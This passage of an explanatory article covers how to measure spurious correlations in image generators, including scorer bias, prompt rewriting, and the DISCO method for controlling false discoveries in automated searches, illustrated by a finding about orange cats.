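The researchers controlled the training set for the coloured digits, so they could document both the correlation and the failure. No study of a model trained on web pictures has counted a correlation in the training data and then shown the same model following it against an explicit request. Seshadri and colleagues came close with occupations, but found few cases where the correlation overrode the request. The full link from a training correlation to an ignored request is understudied, though stereotypes and missing objects on their own are not.

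### No single correct picture

Researchers can calculate a classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because each picture has one correct label. A prompt such as "a duck" has countless correct pictures, so to measure an image generator's accuracy, researchers must first choose an attribute to check, such as the background, and decide which values are acceptable.

Explicit prompts make shortcuts easier to measure. A researcher could ask for a duck or a dog on either a pond or a lawn, measure how often each of the four combinations succeeds, and report the lowest rate. This is similar to worst-group accuracy, but it covers only the attributes the researcher thought to vary, and someone still has to judge every picture.

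Image generation tasks rarely have a correct answer, so for almost any ordinary prompt, someone has to decide what a good picture would look like. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an exception. It gave image models the left half of a pattern and asked them to complete it by reflection. A program then checked that the two halves matched and that the model had kept the original half. In one test, GPT Image 2 succeeded with 70 of 100 patterns made of stacked symbols.

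A detail that the model adds by default may also be a fair reading of the prompt. Someone illustrating a guide to wetland animals and someone who wants a duck for a farmyard scene might both type "a duck", but water around the duck would be useful only to the first.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

To show that a correlation comes from the training data, researchers must examine that data. They could do so for early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on collections that LAION published as lists of web links and captions. In December 2023, LAION withdrew the largest collection, LAION-5B, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

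The withdrawal was necessary, but it made earlier work harder to repeat. The new list is not exactly the one the models learned from, and some of the linked pictures have since disappeared from the web. Most commercial models have no public list.

Even when the training data are available, their size makes them hard to study. A program can quickly find every caption that contains the word "duck", but captions often don't mention the water in the image, so researchers have to train a classifier to detect it, and the classifier may make mistakes. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, had to label the people in LAION-400M automatically.

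### Prompts that change on the way to the model

Some commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. If a user types "a gentle cat", the language model might expand this to "a fluffy ginger cat dozing on a sunny windowsill". The image model then draws an orange cat because the rewritten prompt includes the word "ginger". The association between gentleness and orange fur is in the language model, so retraining the image model would not remove it.

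Prompt rewriting can also hide a shortcut. When GPT-4 described the tea cup of iced coke in more detail, DALL·E 3 drew it somewhat better, although its image model had not changed. Without access to the rewritten prompt, a researcher can measure how the whole system behaves but can't tell which part is responsible.

### Scorers that share the associations

People can judge only so many pictures, so most large tests use automatic scorers. These scorers also learned from pictures and text, so they can take shortcuts too. In the earlier examples, CLIPScore scored iced coke in a glass higher than iced coke in the requested tea cup, and the judge models in IMPLICIT-Bench, the set of stereotype prompts, gave stereotype ratings to the woman with hunting trophies.

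Errors that a scorer shares with the generator do more damage than random ones. If both associate coke with glasses, the scorer will miss the failures this causes, and the generator will appear more reliable than it is. A scorer can agree well with human judgments across a whole benchmark and still have this problem, because the unusual pictures where it occurs may be a small part of the benchmark.

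Benchmarks can also become outdated. ImageNet-C tests whether classifiers can cope with distorted pictures, but web collections already contain common distortions such as blur, so a high score may mean only that a model has seen them in training. Another abstract from the ICLR 2025 SCSL Workshop gives this reason for replacing it with LAION-C, which uses six new kinds of distortion. Prompts for image generators could become outdated in the same way. If people publish enough pictures of iced coke in tea cups to discuss the famous failure, later models may learn that combination without getting better at other unusual requests.

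### Matched prompts

Matched prompts avoid some of these problems. IMPLICIT-Bench and CF-World (the benchmark of altered natural laws) have several prompts for each scene that are meant to differ in one respect, so a researcher can compare the same model's outputs across prompts. The researcher can find that one adjective produces more orange cats than another without knowing what share of cats should be orange. If a scorer mistakes brown cats for orange ones equally often for both adjectives, that error alone will not create a difference.

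Comparing images from two prompts is reliable only if the prompts match closely, and changing even one word can suggest other changes to the scene. Someone also has to think of the comparison in advance, which is unlikely when no one suspects the shortcut, as with the classifier that relied on a source tag in pictures of horses.

### Automated search and false discoveries

An AI agent can search for unsuspected patterns by proposing hypotheses, writing prompts to test them and examining the results. But if it tests many hypotheses, some false ones will appear to be true by chance. If it tested 200 false hypotheses, with a 5% chance of accepting each, it would wrongly accept about ten.

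Madras and colleagues found that existing search methods often produce false claims. In one case, GPT Image 2 was prompted to describe its own behaviour, and an agent turned the answer into the hypothesis that the model often fails to mirror intricate patterns or patterns on dark backgrounds. In a new test, the model succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts.

Their method, DISCO, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false:

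FDR = E[false findings / all findings]

(The fraction counts as zero if there are no findings.) For each hypothesis, the agent chooses a statistical test before it sees any results. It then tests a batch of prompts and obtains a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the pattern did not exist. DISCO converts this to an e-value:

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

At κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If the pattern doesn't exist, the average e-value is at most 1. An e-value therefore works like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the pattern is real, since betting on a false pattern makes no profit on average. The agent can test a promising hypothesis again and multiply the e-values, so three batches with p = 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

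At the end, DISCO ranks the hypotheses by their total evidence E. In its basic form, the rule accepts the top k hypotheses, where k is the largest rank that satisfies

k · E_k ≥ K / α

Here E_k is the evidence for the hypothesis at rank k, K is the number of hypotheses, and α is the permitted false discovery rate. The table uses invented evidence and α = 10%.

| Rank k | Evidence E_k | k · E_k | K = 10 (needs 100) | K = 20 (needs 200) |
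|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | passes | fails |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | passes | fails |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | fails | fails |

Older versions of this rule need the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. The search for patterns in cat pictures had a budget of 400 prompts in batches of 20, which allowed for up to 20 hypotheses. If the agent spent two batches on each, it would test only ten, but the older rule would still require as much evidence as for 20 hypotheses and, in this example, would report nothing. DISCO counts only the hypotheses it has tested and would report three.

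This flexibility could undermine the guarantee, because lucky results could influence how many hypotheses an agent tests if it sees them. The main version of DISCO therefore hides the pictures from the agent that chooses hypotheses and shows it only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong. Another version reveals more but can give a looser guarantee. The published results combine both versions.

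To check the findings, Madras and colleagues tested each one again on 100 new prompts. These are the average results per run for the cat pictures:

| Method | Findings | Confirmed | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the image model about itself | 9.20 | 5.91 | 35% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 9.20 | 6.11 | 31% |
| Adaptive red teaming with the older rule | 5.66 | 5.23 | 10% |
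| Batch-by-batch search with the older rule | 3.38 | 3.14 | 0% |
| DISCO | 6.81 | 6.50 | 2% |

Adaptive red teaming, in which an agent bases each new set of difficult prompts on the previous results, found almost as many real patterns as DISCO but more false ones. DISCO found about twice as many real patterns as the most similar method with error control. Its lead over red teaming with the older rule is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. In the mirroring task, DISCO found only about one confirmed pattern per run.

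### Orange cats

Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the search, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image generated the cat pictures. None of the prompts was supposed to name a coat colour. One confirmed finding was that prompts for a gentle, patient or docile cat produced significantly more orange cats than prompts for an aggressive, angry or hissing one.

Madras and colleagues illustrate this finding with three pictures but don't give the two percentages alongside it. The difference probably wasn't tiny, since it was statistically significant with only 100 prompts. If half the prompts were for gentle cats and half for aggressive ones, for example, 5 orange cats in one group and 14 in the other would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, but 5 and 13 would not.

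The result is good evidence of a pattern in how this model responds to prompts like the agent's. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not extend to prompts worded differently. An agent might put gentle cats on sunny windowsills and aggressive ones in dark alleys, and the setting could then affect the colour. Pairs of prompts that differed only in the adjective would be a better test.

Repeating the test protects against chance results but not against a consistent scoring error. The repeat used the same agent model as the search, with raters that the agent created. If those raters tended to call a cream-coloured cat orange in warm light, they could make the same mistake both times. People could check for such errors by labelling a sample of the pictures without seeing the prompts.

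The guarantee applies to the list of findings as a whole, not to each finding. At α = 10%, up to a tenth of the findings may be false on average, and the method can't identify which. In these experiments, there was also a roughly 3% chance that the guarantee did not hold. The agent tests only the hypotheses it generates, so a short list is not evidence that a model has few shortcuts.

A statistically significant pattern also isn't necessarily a fault. Another confirmed finding was that the model drew a higher share of right-handed people in sports than in everyday tasks such as writing or peeling fruit. Most people are right-handed, so a high share may be realistic, and the finding doesn't show which set of images is closer to reality.

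Finally, the orange cats are only a default, produced when the prompt names no colour. The model may have learned to link orange with friendliness from captions about friendly orange cats, or a language model may have added the colour while rewriting the prompt. To look for an override failure, a researcher could ask for "a gentle black cat" and "an aggressive black cat" and count the orange cats in each set of images. If they appeared mainly in the gentle set, the model would be following the association despite an explicit request for black.
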